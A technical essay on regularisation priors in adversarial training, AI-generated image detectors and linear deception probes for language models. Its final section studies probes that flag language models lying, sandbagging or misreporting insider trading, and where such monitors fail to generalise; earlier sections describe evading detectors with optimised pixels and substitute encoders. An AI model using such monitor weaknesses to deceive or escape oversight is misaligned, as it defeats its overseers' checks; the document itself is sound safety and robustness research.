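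Having too many parameters doesn't seem to be why networks get worse at classifying attacked images late in training. Error on these images showed double descent as the networks grew wider, and the widest networks did best, although they also got worse late in training. Wide networks are still worth using here, but someone has to decide when to stop training them.

### More data for the same accuracy

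One explanation is that a robust classifier needs more examples than an ordinary one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple model with two classes. Each class is a cloud of Gaussian noise around its own centre, and the two centres are mirror images. With a suitable noise level, a single labelled example is enough to train a linear classifier with an error of at most 1%. To keep the error that low when an attacker can change each of d features by up to ε, a designer needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, unless ε is very small. No method can use fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d.

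For example, a classifier might use 10,000 features, each with a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and noise with a standard deviation of 6. The designer doesn't know the means, so they reverse the signs of the training examples from the second class and use the average of all the examples as the weights. With one training example, new inputs from the first class score about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3,600, so the error is about 0.3%. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.25 can lower the score by about 12,100, which causes most inputs to be misclassified. With ten training examples, the attacker can lower the score by only about 4,300, and the scores vary less, so almost every input is still classified correctly.

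Noise in the weights raises the score of an ordinary input about as often as it lowers it, so it mostly cancels. An attacker chooses each change to the input to match the sign of the corresponding weight, so none of the noise cancels.

The lower bound applies when the class centre is drawn from a known Gaussian distribution. It holds for every learning method, including one that uses that distribution as its prior, so even a perfectly chosen prior can't make up for the missing data in this model.

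Other kinds of prior knowledge can help. In a second model, every feature is +1 or −1, with some flipped at random. Linear classifiers again need far more examples to be robust. A classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 doesn't need the extra examples, because rounding erases any change smaller than 1. Schmidt and colleagues think this is why robustness is relatively easy on handwritten digits, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Rounding doesn't work this way for CIFAR-10. Their network fitted the attacked training images completely but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% of unattacked ones.

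### Weight decay that follows the gradient

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, argued that ordinary weight decay does poorly in adversarial training because its strength is fixed. They found the same dilemma as Rice and colleagues. Even the best fixed value, 0.00089 on CIFAR-10, left some robust overfitting. They proposed recalculating the decay at every step as

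λₜ = a · ‖gradient of the loss with respect to the weights‖ / ‖w‖,

where the designer chooses the constant a. This keeps the pull towards zero at a constant fraction of the pull from the training loss. With a = 0.022 and a weight norm of 10, a gradient norm of 0.5 gives a decay of 0.0011, and a gradient norm of 2 gives 0.0044. The decay therefore strengthens when the network is working hard to fit something, such as a mislabelled image late in training, and fades when little is left to learn. Adversarial training of a linear regression adjusts its shrinkage in a somewhat similar way.

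Robust accuracy, the share of attacked test images classified correctly, rose from 45.2% with the best fixed decay to 50.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 22.5% to 27.2% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on unattacked images also rose on both datasets. The comparison was fair to fixed decay, because the researchers tried up to twice as many settings for it. Both versions already used early stopping on held-out images, and the gains beyond it were larger than Rice and colleagues got from any fixed penalty.

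On CIFAR-10, training with the fixed weight decay stopped a long way from the MAP estimate for its own prior. Its objective, the training loss plus ½λ‖w‖₂², ended at 0.58, of which about 0.56 was penalty. The adaptively trained network had a weight norm of 7 instead of 36 and reached 0.08 on the same objective, although it wasn't trained to minimise that objective. It did better than the fixed-decay network on this measure on four of the six datasets, but worse on CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

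These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs and so makes those outputs largely insensitive to the overall size of the layer's weights. We therefore can't attribute the robustness to the small weights themselves. The smaller norm may be a by-product of whatever else the adaptive rule changes during training.

### When a defence only hinders the attack

All these figures depend on the attack used to measure them, and a defence can make an attack fail without making the classifier robust. This is called gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. Suppose a linear detector gives a bad input a score of 1, and its designer multiplies all the weights and the bias by 100. The score becomes 100, and the computed probability that the input is bad rounds to exactly 1, but evasion is no harder. A program that calculates the gradient of the loss from this rounded probability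 gets 0 for every feature. A PGD attack that uses this gradient never moves from its starting point, so the detector appears perfectly robust.

A penalty can have a similar effect. Suppose a designer penalises the size of the input gradient at each training image. A network can keep this penalty low if its loss is flat for changes up to 0.01 and climbs steeply after that. The first-order formula then predicts that an attack of size 0.03 does no harm, but the attack succeeds. Logit pairing, which penalises differences between the raw class scores of paired images, such as an image and its attacked version, is a real example. Marius Mosbach and colleagues showed in 2018 that it can defeat gradient-based attacks without making the network as robust as those attacks suggest.

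Many published defences have failed for this reason. Rice and colleagues list several that stronger attacks later broke. One is thermometer encoding, which converts each pixel value into a row of on-off signals and so leaves no usable gradient.

Adversarial training can also produce gradient masking if the training attack is too weak. To save time, some designers use a single large gradient step instead of ten small ones. The network may then suddenly learn to resist that step while losing its robustness to other attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Rice and colleagues distinguish this from robust overfitting because a stronger attack on the training images reveals it, whereas robust overfitting shows up only on new images.

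Ordinary penalties don't reliably prevent catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that a network trained with an ℓ2 penalty still lost its robustness late in training. Clipping the weights helped somewhat, but training was unstable and the problem could return at any time. A thesis from late 2025, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, reports a severe case in which one single-step method had a robust accuracy of 0.00% at the largest attack size tested on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.13% for ten-step training.

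An evaluator therefore has to adapt the attack to the defence. In the example with the multiplied weights, attacking the score instead of the loss restores the gradient. If a defence has no usable gradient, the evaluator can use an attack that needs only the model's outputs, or prepare one on a substitute model. Demontis and colleagues' results suggest that this substitute should be strongly regularised.

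According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a 2019 checklist by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recommends attacks adapted to the defence, several different kinds of attack, and a check that each attack has run long enough. The usual tool is now AutoAttack, which combines four attacks:

- PGD with automatic step sizes, using the ordinary loss
- the same procedure with a ratio of score differences, which multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves unchanged
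- a search for the nearest point on the boundary
- a random search that needs no gradients

As of September 2026, AutoAttack was still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). AutoAttack's attacks are varied and converge well, but it runs the same four on every model, so a defence could still defeat it by accident or design. RobustBench therefore excludes some kinds of defence known to block gradients and accepts outside evaluations with adaptive attacks.

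### Robust accuracy and overfitting in 2025 and 2026

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen considerably since these early results but is still far below ordinary accuracy. RobustBench lists 59.5% under AutoAttack for a 2019 model trained with extra unlabelled images, where the attack may change each colour value by up to 8/255. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, an unofficial list, gives 71.1% and 70.7% for two models from 2023. The current record is probably higher, since *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that the 70.7% model ranks fifth on RobustBench, behind a 94-layer leader that the unofficial list omits. The best listed models probably still misclassify about a quarter to three tenths of attacked images, on a dataset of small pictures with only ten classes.

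Progress on this ranking may also have slowed. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models in it for this attack, all from 2018 to 2024.

Figures from different papers may not be comparable, because many older ones come from PGD alone. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), another thesis, cites evidence that PGD and similar attacks overestimate robustness. Rice and colleagues measured their error rates with PGD alone, and the rates would probably be higher under AutoAttack. The rise in error late in training is less doubtful, since they used the same attack throughout.

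*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls robust overfitting a central failure mode of adversarial training, and describes early stopping and averaging weights over training as only partial remedies. It adds that large networks are much more robust than compact ones trained in the same way, which is a problem for a detector that has to run with little compute. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and found that robust overfitting was worse at large budgets and fairly mild at 2/255.

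Researchers still disagree about the cause of robust overfitting. *Does Order Matter* (2026) surveys explanations based on the limited expressive power of networks, the stability of training, and particular attacked examples that drive the overfitting. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* attributes it to the training objective. In the usual formula, the attacker maximises the same smooth loss that the designer minimises, although a real attacker only wants a misclassification. The thesis instead has the attacker push the score of a wrong class as far as possible above that of the right one, and reports that this eliminated robust overfitting in its experiments. If other groups confirm the result, a shortage of data would explain less of the overfitting than Schmidt and colleagues' theory suggests. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (May 2026) still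 treats the problem as unsolved.

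## Generated-image detectors: staying close to a pretrained model

A detector of AI-generated images faces distribution shift even when nobody attacks it, because developers keep releasing new image generators. A network that recognises one generator's images almost perfectly can miss nearly all the images from another. Researchers have tried to reduce such failures by starting from a network pretrained on a different task and restricting how far training can move it. The restriction works like a prior centred on the pretrained network instead of on zero.

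### Learning one generator's traces

In 2020 Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 360,000 real photographs and 360,000 images from ProGAN, an early generative adversarial network (GAN). Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, tested this detector on images from other generators. It was 100% accurate on the ProGAN test set. The table gives its accuracy for five other generators, each tested together with matching real images.

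| Generator | Type | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | GAN | 98.6 | 62.9 |
| GauGAN | GAN | 99.4 | 59.1 |
| Latent diffusion | diffusion | 99.6 | 3.1 |
| Guided diffusion | diffusion | 99.1 | 4.7 |
| DALL-E (open version) | autoregressive | 99.6 | 4.9 |

Diffusion models produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, and autoregressive models produce it piece by piece. The detector labelled nearly all of these images as real.

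This detector has not overfitted by the usual definition, because its error on new ProGAN images is close to zero. Cross-validation on ProGAN images would not reveal the problem, and training on more of them would not fix it. Ojha and colleagues found regular frequency patterns in GAN images that were missing from diffusion images. They concluded that the network detects such patterns and classifies everything without them as real, which makes the real class a "sink". Choosing the best threshold separately for each of 19 test sets raised average accuracy from 64.7% to only 76.3%, so a badly placed threshold explains only part of the failure.

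An ordinary ℓ2 penalty can encourage this behaviour. Suppose a linear detector reads two features. One measures ProGAN's trace and is 4 for ProGAN images and 0 for all others. The other measures a fainter sign that all generators share, and is 1 for generated images and 0 for real ones. With a bias of −3, the smallest weights that give ProGAN images a score of 3 are (1.41, 0.35). A diffusion image then scores −2.65 and passes as real. The penalty puts most of the weight on the trace because the trace is the larger signal. Nothing in the training data shows that this is a mistake.

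### A prior centred on pretrained weights

The Gaussian prior for the spam filter had a mean of zero. If the mean is instead a list of pretrained weights w₀, then w − w₀ takes the place of w in the same derivation, and the MAP estimate minimises

Σ loss + λ‖w − w₀‖₂²,

where λ is again 1/(2τ²) for a prior variance of τ².

For example, a designer might take over a spam filter trained by another organisation, in which "lottery" has a weight of 2. In the new training mail, the word appears in three spam messages and no legitimate ones. A prior with a variance of 1 gives the word a weight of 0.88 if centred on zero and 2.28 if centred on 2. If the new mail did not contain the word, the first prior would set its weight to 0 and the second would leave it at 2.

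The same thing happens in a network, at least approximately. Along a direction in which the training loss has curvature h and its minimum at w\*, the penalised solution is

(h·w\* + 2λ·w₀) / (h + 2λ).

The weights move towards w\* where the new data constrain them strongly, which makes h large, and otherwise stay near w₀. In the limit as λ → ∞, or equivalently τ² → 0, every pretrained weight stays exactly at w₀.

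*Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) compared this penalty with ordinary weight decay for fine-tuning, in which training continues from a pretrained network on a new task. The new task needs a new final layer, which has no pretrained weights, so that layer had a separate penalty centred on zero. On photographs of indoor scenes, with 80 training images per class, accuracy was 79.6% with ordinary weight decay and 84.2% with the penalty centred on the pretrained weights. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on the original task, by 24.1 percentage points with ordinary weight decay and by 5.3 with the penalty centred on the pretrained weights.

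Both networks started from the same pretrained weights, so starting there is not enough to keep a network close to them during training. The penalty centred on those weights also did better than freezing some of the early layers. *T-GD* (2020) applied a version of this penalty to detectors of GAN images, again with a separate zero-centred penalty on the final layer.

Freezing the whole pretrained network is the limit in which λ is infinite for the pretrained weights and finite for the final layer. Training then fits only a linear classifier on fixed features, so the earlier results for linear detectors apply directly. In the two-feature example, suppose a pretrained network shrinks ProGAN's trace from 4 to 0.5 and leaves the shared sign at 1. The smallest weights that give ProGAN images a score of 3 are (2.4, 4.8), and a diffusion image scores 1.8, so the detector flags it. Freezing helps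 here because training cannot enlarge the trace again. But if the pretrained network had discarded the shared sign, no final layer could have recovered it.

### Simple classifiers on frozen features

Ojha and colleagues used the image encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. The encoder, which they kept frozen, converts an image into 768 numbers. They tried two classifiers on these numbers. One was linear, and the other gave a new image the label of its nearest neighbours among stored examples. Both used only ProGAN images and matching real ones, like the detectors they were compared with here.

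The 19 test sets covered GANs, diffusion models, an autoregressive model, face swaps and several image-processing networks. The table gives averages as percentages. Average precision summarises, across all thresholds, the share of flagged images that are generated.

| Detector | Accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, all weights trained (better of two versions) | 69.6 | 83.6 |
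| CLIP encoder, all weights trained | 60.6 | 73.4 |
| Frozen CLIP, nine nearest neighbours | 84.3 | 90.1 |
| Frozen CLIP, linear classifier | 81.4 | 93.4 |

On images from the diffusion and autoregressive models alone, the linear classifier was about 82% accurate, compared with 53% to 58% for the convolutional network. Frozen CLIP also did better in the other direction, when the detectors were trained on latent diffusion images and tested on GAN images. Its average precision was 97.3%, compared with 60.2% for the convolutional network.

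This method assumes that features learnt for another purpose already contain a useful difference between real and generated images. Encoders pretrained on ImageNet did much worse than CLIP, so the purpose matters, and centring the prior on just any pretrained network is not enough.

The linear classifier on frozen features could also have a badly placed threshold. On images from one network that renders scenes from layout maps, its average precision was 96.7% but its accuracy was only 59.5%. It ranked the images well, but the threshold chosen on ProGAN images did not suit them. An operator who encounters a new generator has no labelled examples for correcting the threshold.

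### Training only the minor directions

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, let part of the CLIP encoder move. Their method, Effort, uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₙuₙvₙᵀ.

Each term measures how far an input points along the direction vᵢ, multiplies this by the singular value σᵢ, and produces an output along uᵢ. The directions are perpendicular, and the terms run from the largest singular value to the smallest. Effort freezes the largest terms and trains the rest. Two penalties keep the directions perpendicular and the total size of the trained terms near its original value.

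The best version trained only the smallest term in each attention matrix, about 190,000 parameters in an encoder with some 300 million. If both penalties held exactly, this version could only reverse the sign of that term, because once n − 1 perpendicular directions are fixed, the last must lie along a single line. The method therefore depends on the penalties being soft.

Yan and colleagues compared Effort with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and adds a trainable low-rank matrix to it. All the detectors in the table started from CLIP and were trained on ProGAN images. Accuracies are percentages averaged over the same 19 test sets.

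| Method | What training can change in the encoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier only | nothing | 81.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | every weight | 86.2 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | one added term per adapted matrix, in any direction | 93.0 |
| Effort, 256 terms | the 256 smallest terms of each adapted matrix | 92.1 |
| Effort, one term | the smallest term of each adapted matrix | 95.2 |

These restrictions encode different preferences. The centred ℓ2 penalty favours small changes, regardless of direction. LoRA favours changes in a few directions, which are learned during training, but does not itself limit the size of those changes. Effort favours keeping the encoder's main directions unchanged and learning the signs of generated images in the directions that the encoder uses least.

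Yan and colleagues argue that this works because generated images imitate real ones, so a detector should keep the encoder's knowledge of what an image shows and look for differences within each kind of content. Their measurements support this only in part. They measured the effective rank of the features, which is roughly how many independent directions carry information. For face images, Effort kept 159 of 160 directions and LoRA kept 137. For general images, the difference was small even though there was a two-point gain in accuracy: Effort kept 316 of 479 directions and LoRA kept 304.

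The results for full fine-tuning also conflict. Fully trained CLIP reached 86.2% here but only 60.6% in Ojha and colleagues' experiment, although both used the same training generator and test sets. The two groups used different learning rates and batch sizes, so training settings may explain much of the apparent benefit of freezing.

The generalisation bounds do not help in choosing between these methods. A linear classifier on frozen CLIP has 769 parameters, including its constant. At 16 bits each, the Occam bound adds about 0.08 to the training error when there are 720,000 training images. For Effort's 190,000 parameters, the same encoding adds more than 1, so the bound is useless. Effort still did better on images from new generators, which neither bound covers.

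Effort, trained on images from one version of Stable Diffusion, was 91.1% accurate on GenImage, a collection made mostly with diffusion models. This was 11.6 points above the linear classifier on frozen CLIP. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) cautions that GenImage's real and generated images are compressed differently, so a detector can score well partly by recognising compression.

### New generators and compressed images

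Detectors that did well on the 19 test sets have mostly failed on recent images. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 126,600 images made by 26 generators from 2025 and 2026 and matched them with an equal number of real images. They saved every image as a JPEG so that detectors could not use file format to tell the two apart. They tested the published versions of earlier detectors, then retrained each on 5% of the collection and tested it on the rest. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

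| Detector | Published version, real images | Published version, generated images | Retrained, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network of 2020 | 96.2 | 9.4 | 84.8 |
| Frozen CLIP, linear classifier | 54.8 | 50.9 | 78.5 |
| Effort | 86.0 | 9.3 | 70.3 |

The published Effort detector classified more than 90% of the generated images as real, much as the convolutional network had done with diffusion images. The linear classifier did little better than chance on both classes.

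Retraining gave each detector about 240 images from each generator. A strong prior should help most when examples are scarce, yet the convolutional network beat both CLIP detectors. This may be because CLIP's final features leave out fine detail that distinguishes recent generated images. Ding and colleagues' detector, which applies fixed filters for texture, colour and frequency, reached 88.5% with only about a million weights. But the missing detail doesn't explain why Effort, which can adjust the encoder, did worse than the frozen version. A prior that helps a detector trained on ProGAN images recognise those from early diffusion models may not help one trained on examples from the generators it will be used to detect.

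Images that circulate online are harder still. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 generated or edited images, many of which had circulated as evidence for claims about public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Effort flagged 28.0% of the fakes and 20.7% of the photographs. At that false positive rate, most flagged images would be false alarms wherever fakes are rare. All ten visual detectors in the study did worse than their own averages on other benchmarks. Their AUROC also fell, by 7 to 45 points, so a new threshold alone would not restore their performance.

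Yu and colleagues also fully fine-tuned a different pretrained encoder on three collections of generated images. The better version averaged 95.0% balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on real and fake images) on eight other benchmarks but 60.6% on this one. General-purpose models that process both images and text did better, scoring up to 79.2%. They could sometimes use knowledge of the event, such as the fact that the Hollywood sign had survived a wildfire. Some of the fakes were also genuine photographs with small edits, so most of the image was real.

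Compression alone causes much of the trouble. *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that the linear classifier on frozen CLIP scored 64.3% at the highest JPEG quality and 57.5% at quality 75 (chance is 50%). Detectors that rely on fine pixel detail can lose more. In *TextRich* (2026), one such detector, NPR, was the best of those tested on clean images from GPT-Image-2, but compression greatly reduced its detection rate. Researchers still propose detectors built on frozen encoders, as in *SSAFE* (2026).

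### An attacker with the same encoder

An attacker can compress or blur an image to evade a detector. Ojha and colleagues found their linear classifier fairly robust to both, and argued that an attacker would have little reason to degrade an image until it was visibly blurred. An attacker who optimises each pixel against the detector can reduce its accuracy more, with less visible change to the image.

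A detector on frozen features computes w·φ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the encoder's output for the image x. If the attacker changes the image by δ, the score changes by at most

‖w‖₂ · ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂.

A penalty on the final layer limits the size of its weights, ‖w‖₂, but not how far the features move when the pixels change. If ‖w‖₂ is 2, a small pixel change that moves the features by 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.2, but one that moves them by 5 can change it by 10. A frozen encoder stays as sensitive as pretraining left it, and CLIP was trained to match images to captions, not to resist small changes. A prior centred on CLIP therefore gives no reason to expect robustness.

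*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors, including a retrained version of the linear classifier on frozen CLIP. An attacker with full knowledge of a detector could almost completely reverse its ranking of real and generated images, and this held for all seven. Attacks prepared on one CLIP-based detector worked well against the others, even though the detectors used the encoder in different ways. Those attacks barely affected two convolutional networks, and attacks prepared on those two networks had little effect on the linear CLIP classifier.

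*Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023) claims that CLIP features are largely independent of low-level traces and so give "some immunity" to attacks on those traces. This protection seems to hold against an attacker who targets the traces that convolutional networks use, but it does not extend to one who targets CLIP.

A public encoder may therefore give the attacker most of a good substitute model. If the detector's encoder is frozen, the attacker lacks only the 769 numbers in the final layer, and can estimate those from similar images. Effort changes more of the encoder, but still starts from public weights and keeps most of them. The claim about public encoders is an inference from Eddoubi and colleagues' results, because their substitutes were complete trained detectors, not the bare encoder. Their tests of Effort don't settle the question either. Attacks prepared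 on all seven detectors together lowered its AUROC moderately, but its AUROC on unaltered images was already as low as 0.70.

Using a less common encoder might slow such an attacker, but attacks designed against several kinds of detector at once transferred to every detector the researchers tested, including the convolutional networks. A designer can instead change the centre of the prior. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) describes a detector whose encoder was first adversarially trained to keep its features for an attacked image close to the original encoder's features for the clean one. This training penalises changes in the encoder's outputs, whereas the centred ℓ2 penalty applies to changes in its weights. The detector lost little accuracy on clean images and did much better on attacked ones. The evaluation used a single gradient-based attack, so it doesn't show how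 the detector would fare against the more varied attacks that evaluators now recommend.

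## Deception probes: few examples and thousands of features

A deception probe is a linear classifier that flags a language model's answers when they look deceptive, using the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text. As with the linear classifier on frozen CLIP features, the large network stays fixed and training sets only the classifier's weights and bias. The CLIP detector had 768 features and 720,000 training images, but a deception probe often has thousands of features and a few hundred examples, so the penalty has much more influence over which classifier training produces.

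### What a probe reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, each list has 4,096 entries. A probe takes the lists from one layer, computes w·x + b for each token of an answer, and usually averages the scores. This takes little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway.

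Labelled examples of deception are scarce, so researchers mostly induce it. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did this with pairs of instructions in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe the procedure in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). The model reads a true statement twice, once after being told to pretend to be an honest person and once after being told to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe receives only the activations on the statement, without its last five tokens, so an example might stop at "The blue whale is the". The words are identical in both cases, so the probe has to rely on whatever trace the instruction leaves in the activations. Researchers hope this trace reflects an intention to deceive.

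Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with an ℓ2 penalty of λ = 10 to standardised activations from Llama-3.3-70B, then tested it on richer scenarios that it had not trained on. In role-play, Llama plays a character with a reason to lie. In the insider-trading scenario, it acts as a trader that has used inside information and has to report on its trades. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports that the probe's AUROC on role-play was 0.964. Natarajan and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.96 for the probe on insider trading and on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on some tasks.

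In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) repeated the role-play test with the same penalty, at layer 22 of 80. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.963 and caught 86.7% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate, which they say matches the original results.

That 1% was measured on 1,000 ordinary chat answers, which have nothing to do with deception. Honest answers in a tempting role-play scenario may set off the probe far more often. For a probe on another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, Casademunt and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.817 on role-play and a detection rate of 90.1% at 1% false positives. The two figures can't come from the same set of honest answers, because the second implies an AUROC of at least 0.89. The AUROC probably compares deceptive with honest role-play answers, while the false positive rate comes from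 ordinary chat.

### More directions than examples

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Discarding ambiguous answers left 59 honest and 172 deceptive ones. Once the mean is subtracted, these 231 lists of activations span at most 230 of the space's 4,096 dimensions. The training data don't constrain the probe's weights along the other 3,866 or more, because changing the weights there shifts every training score by the same amount, which the bias can cancel.

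Unless some of the 231 lists are redundant, the probe could also fit random labels perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it has found deception. The ℓ2 penalty sets the weights to zero along directions that don't appear in the training data, and its strength determines how the probe weights the directions that do.

In an extreme case, *Rift* (2026) trained each ℓ2-penalised probe on honest and false answers to just 12 questions about one subject (geography, science or history), using a model whose activations have 1,536 entries. Each probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two subjects. *Rift* warns that the false answers may share a sentence template, which the probes could detect instead of deception. Testing on another subject would not reveal this if the template stayed the same.

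With this many features, λ = 10 is a fairly weak prior. In the most common software, λ multiplies half the squared norm and the loss is summed, which gives each weight a Gaussian prior with variance 0.1. A typical standardised input has a squared length of about 4,096, so before training, the probe's score for it has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 4,096), or about 20. Roughly four in five probes drawn from this prior would give the answer a probability of deception above 99% or below 1%. A designer who wanted the prior to favour intermediate probabilities for a typical answer would need a λ in the thousands.

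### The strong-penalty limit

Many researchers skip logistic regression and use the difference between the average activations of the two classes as the weight vector. This difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation and has no penalty to tune, though logistic regression approaches it as the ℓ2 penalty becomes very strong.

Suppose there are N examples, half of them deceptive (y = +1) and half honest (y = −1), with mean activations μ₊ and μ₋. The probe minimises

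Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ·scoreᵢ)) + λ‖w‖₂²,

with no penalty on the bias b. Write pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(yᵢ·scoreᵢ)) for the probability that the probe gives to the wrong label of example i.

1. With all weights and the bias at 0, the objective equals N·ln 2. The minimum can't be higher, so λ‖w‖₂² is at most N·ln 2. As λ grows, the weights shrink to 0 and every score approaches b.
2. At the minimum, the slope with respect to b is zero, which requires Σ pᵢyᵢ = 0. With equal classes and all scores close to b, this is possible only if b is close to 0. Every pᵢ then approaches ½.
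3. The slope with respect to w is also zero, which requires 2λw = Σ pᵢyᵢxᵢ. With every pᵢ at ½, the right-hand side is N(μ₊ − μ₋)/4.

The weights are therefore approximately N(μ₊ − μ₋)/(8λ). They shrink towards zero as λ grows, but their direction approaches the difference between the means. The smaller scale doesn't affect the AUROC.

A free bias makes the result hold for unequal classes too. If N₊ and N₋ are the class sizes, pᵢ approaches N₋/N for deceptive examples and N₊/N for honest ones, and the sum in step 3 becomes (N₊N₋/N)(μ₊ − μ₋). With the bias fixed at 0, the direction would be N₊μ₊ − N₋μ₋, which is the difference between the means only if the classes are balanced.

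At the other end of the range, as λ approaches 0, the weights for separable data grow without limit and their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin separator. The directions at the two ends can differ a lot. Suppose the deceptive examples are (4, 1) and (0, 1), and the honest ones are (−4, −1) and (0, −1). The first feature differs more between the classes on average, but the second is more consistent within each class.

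| λ | Weights | First weight divided by second |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | growing without limit | 0 |
| 0.01 | (0.73, 3.40) | 0.2 |
| 1 | (0.42, 0.49) | 0.9 |
| 10 | (0.14, 0.08) | 1.7 |
| very large | shrinking to 0 | 2 |

Every probe in the table classifies the four training examples correctly, but the probes disagree about new examples. The probe trained with λ = 0.01 classifies an answer at (−2, 1) as deceptive, while the one trained with λ = 1 classifies it as honest. The correct label depends on which feature still tracks deception in the new setting, and we can't determine that from the training data.

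### Logistic regression against difference of means

Bajwa and Poesio compared the two kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B. They made a pair of examples from each of 306 true facts and held out 20% of the facts for testing, which left about 490 training examples. Each kind of probe had two versions, one that read only the last token and one that read an average over all tokens. A fifth probe learnt how much weight to give each token.

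On new facts from the same source, three of the five probes had an AUROC of 1.000 and the lowest had 0.948. On AI Liar, a separate collection of 54 examples, all but one of the probes scored above 0.95, and the averaged difference-of-means probe scored highest at 0.992. On a third collection, of 742 role-play examples, the best probe was averaged logistic regression, which reached only 0.706.

The two collections differ in what counts as deception. In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive answers have the same words, and only the model's instructions change, just as in the training pairs. In role-play, the instructions stay the same and the answers differ. A probe trained to recognise a change of instructions does well where the instructions change, so the 0.992 is weaker evidence that it detects lies than it seems. Model size may also matter, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe on the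 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.964 on the same kind of role-play.

With both collections combined, averaged logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.722, and the best difference-of-means probe, which read only the last token, had 0.696. Logistic regression on the last token alone had 0.571. The choice of tokens therefore changed the AUROC of logistic regression by 0.151, while the best probes of each kind differed by only 0.026. For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, a difference-of-means probe did best, so neither end of the regularisation range is better in general.

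This comparison doesn't isolate penalty strength. Bajwa and Poesio standardised the activations for logistic regression but apparently not for the difference of means. As the penalty on standardised activations grows, the logistic regression direction, converted back to the original units, approaches the mean difference with each entry divided by that feature's variance. The two probes therefore differ in their priors about scale as well as in λ. Bajwa and Poesio also chose the layer with a difference-of-means probe, which they acknowledge slightly favours that method.

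### Choosing which directions to keep

Yoo and Skapars tried a different prior that rules out most directions altogether. They started with the role-play probe with λ = 10 on all 4,096 dimensions. This probe had an AUROC of 0.874 when the model was asked to confirm that it had not used inside information, 0.706 on the model's insider-trading reports, and 0.606 on sandbagging.

They then ran a principal component analysis on the role-play activations, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them, and kept the first 100. A probe trained on labelled examples from the new collections, using only these 100 components, reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95. The activations therefore contained the information needed for all three collections, but the direction learned from role-play captured it poorly.

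Yoo and Skapars tested how well role-play training could do with the right components. They added components one at a time, each time keeping the one that most improved AUROC on labelled answers from the new collection, but fitted the weights on role-play alone. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. Because it used labels from the collection under test, its result is an upper limit for methods that lack those labels, not an estimate of how well a probe would do in deployment.

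The other approach used no labels from the new collections. For each component, a language model (GPT-5-mini) read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. It described the contrast between them and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that contrast would be for spotting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6. The researchers kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs.

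| Directions available to the role-play probe | AUROC, insider-trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components judged general | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The judged components closed 78% of the gap to the ceiling on insider-trading reports and 25% on sandbagging.

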